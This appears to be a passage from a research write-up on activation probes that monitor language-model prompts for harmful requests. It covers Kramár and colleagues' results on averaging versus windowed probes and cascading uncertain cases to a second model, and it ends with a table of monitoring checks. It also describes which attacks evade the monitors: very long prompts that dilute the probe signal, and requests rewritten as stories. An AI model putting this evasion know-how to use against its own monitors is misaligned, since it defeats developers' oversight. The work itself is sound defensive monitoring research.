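The linear probe catches most short attacks and almost no long ones. It averages its score over all tokens, so a harmful request of 900 tokens contributes only 0.1% of the average in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. The activations may signal the attack as clearly as in a short prompt, but averaging them with the surrounding code weakens the signal. An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight, but it still misses 87.9% of long attacks.

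Using the highest token score instead of the average catches the attacks that averaging misses, but a long harmless prompt can have hundreds of thousands of tokens, and any one of them could score high by accident. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest, which keeps the rates of both missed attacks and false alarms low. Training on long prompts also worked, but the training cost was 22 times as high.

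This failure would be hard to notice in use. The linear probe flagged 0.5% of long harmless prompts, fewer than the 1.05% of short ones, so a developer who tracked only false alarms would think the monitor was working well. Finding the problem requires labelled attacks of the new kind. A good result on one kind of new data also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. The preferred probe missed 2.4% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks but 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

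Passing uncertain cases to a language model reduces errors with little extra compute. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. They accepted prompts below the lower one, flagged prompts above the upper one, and sent the rest, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two classifiers together made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide. But this helps only when the probe is unsure. If the probe scores a long attack below the lower threshold, the attack is accepted without reaching the language model.

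Knowing what a probe responds to would help a developer choose which kinds of new data to test it on. Removing a direction or steering with it can partly show what the probe responds to, even if neither repairs the model. The table below lists the check each monitoring question requires and the signal best suited to answering it. Every check should use data similar to what the monitor will process in practice.

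| Monitoring question | Required check | Suitable signal |
|---|---|---|
| Which outputs are most likely to be wrong? | Compare the probe with output confidence on the same cases, and on several attempts at the same problem | Output confidence, unless the probe clearly beats it |
| Which errors does confidence miss? | Compare the exclusive catch with its chance level, and the pair of monitors with confidence alone at the same total number of flags | Confidence combined with a probe |
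| Will something go wrong before there is any output? | Compare a position-zero probe with the prompt's text, a second model's prediction and the entropy of the first token | A position-zero probe for refusals and format failures; a difficulty predictor for wrong answers |
| What causes the error, and what would fix it? | Remove or add the direction, compare with random directions, and count new errors as well as corrections | The results of the intervention, since no probe score can answer this |
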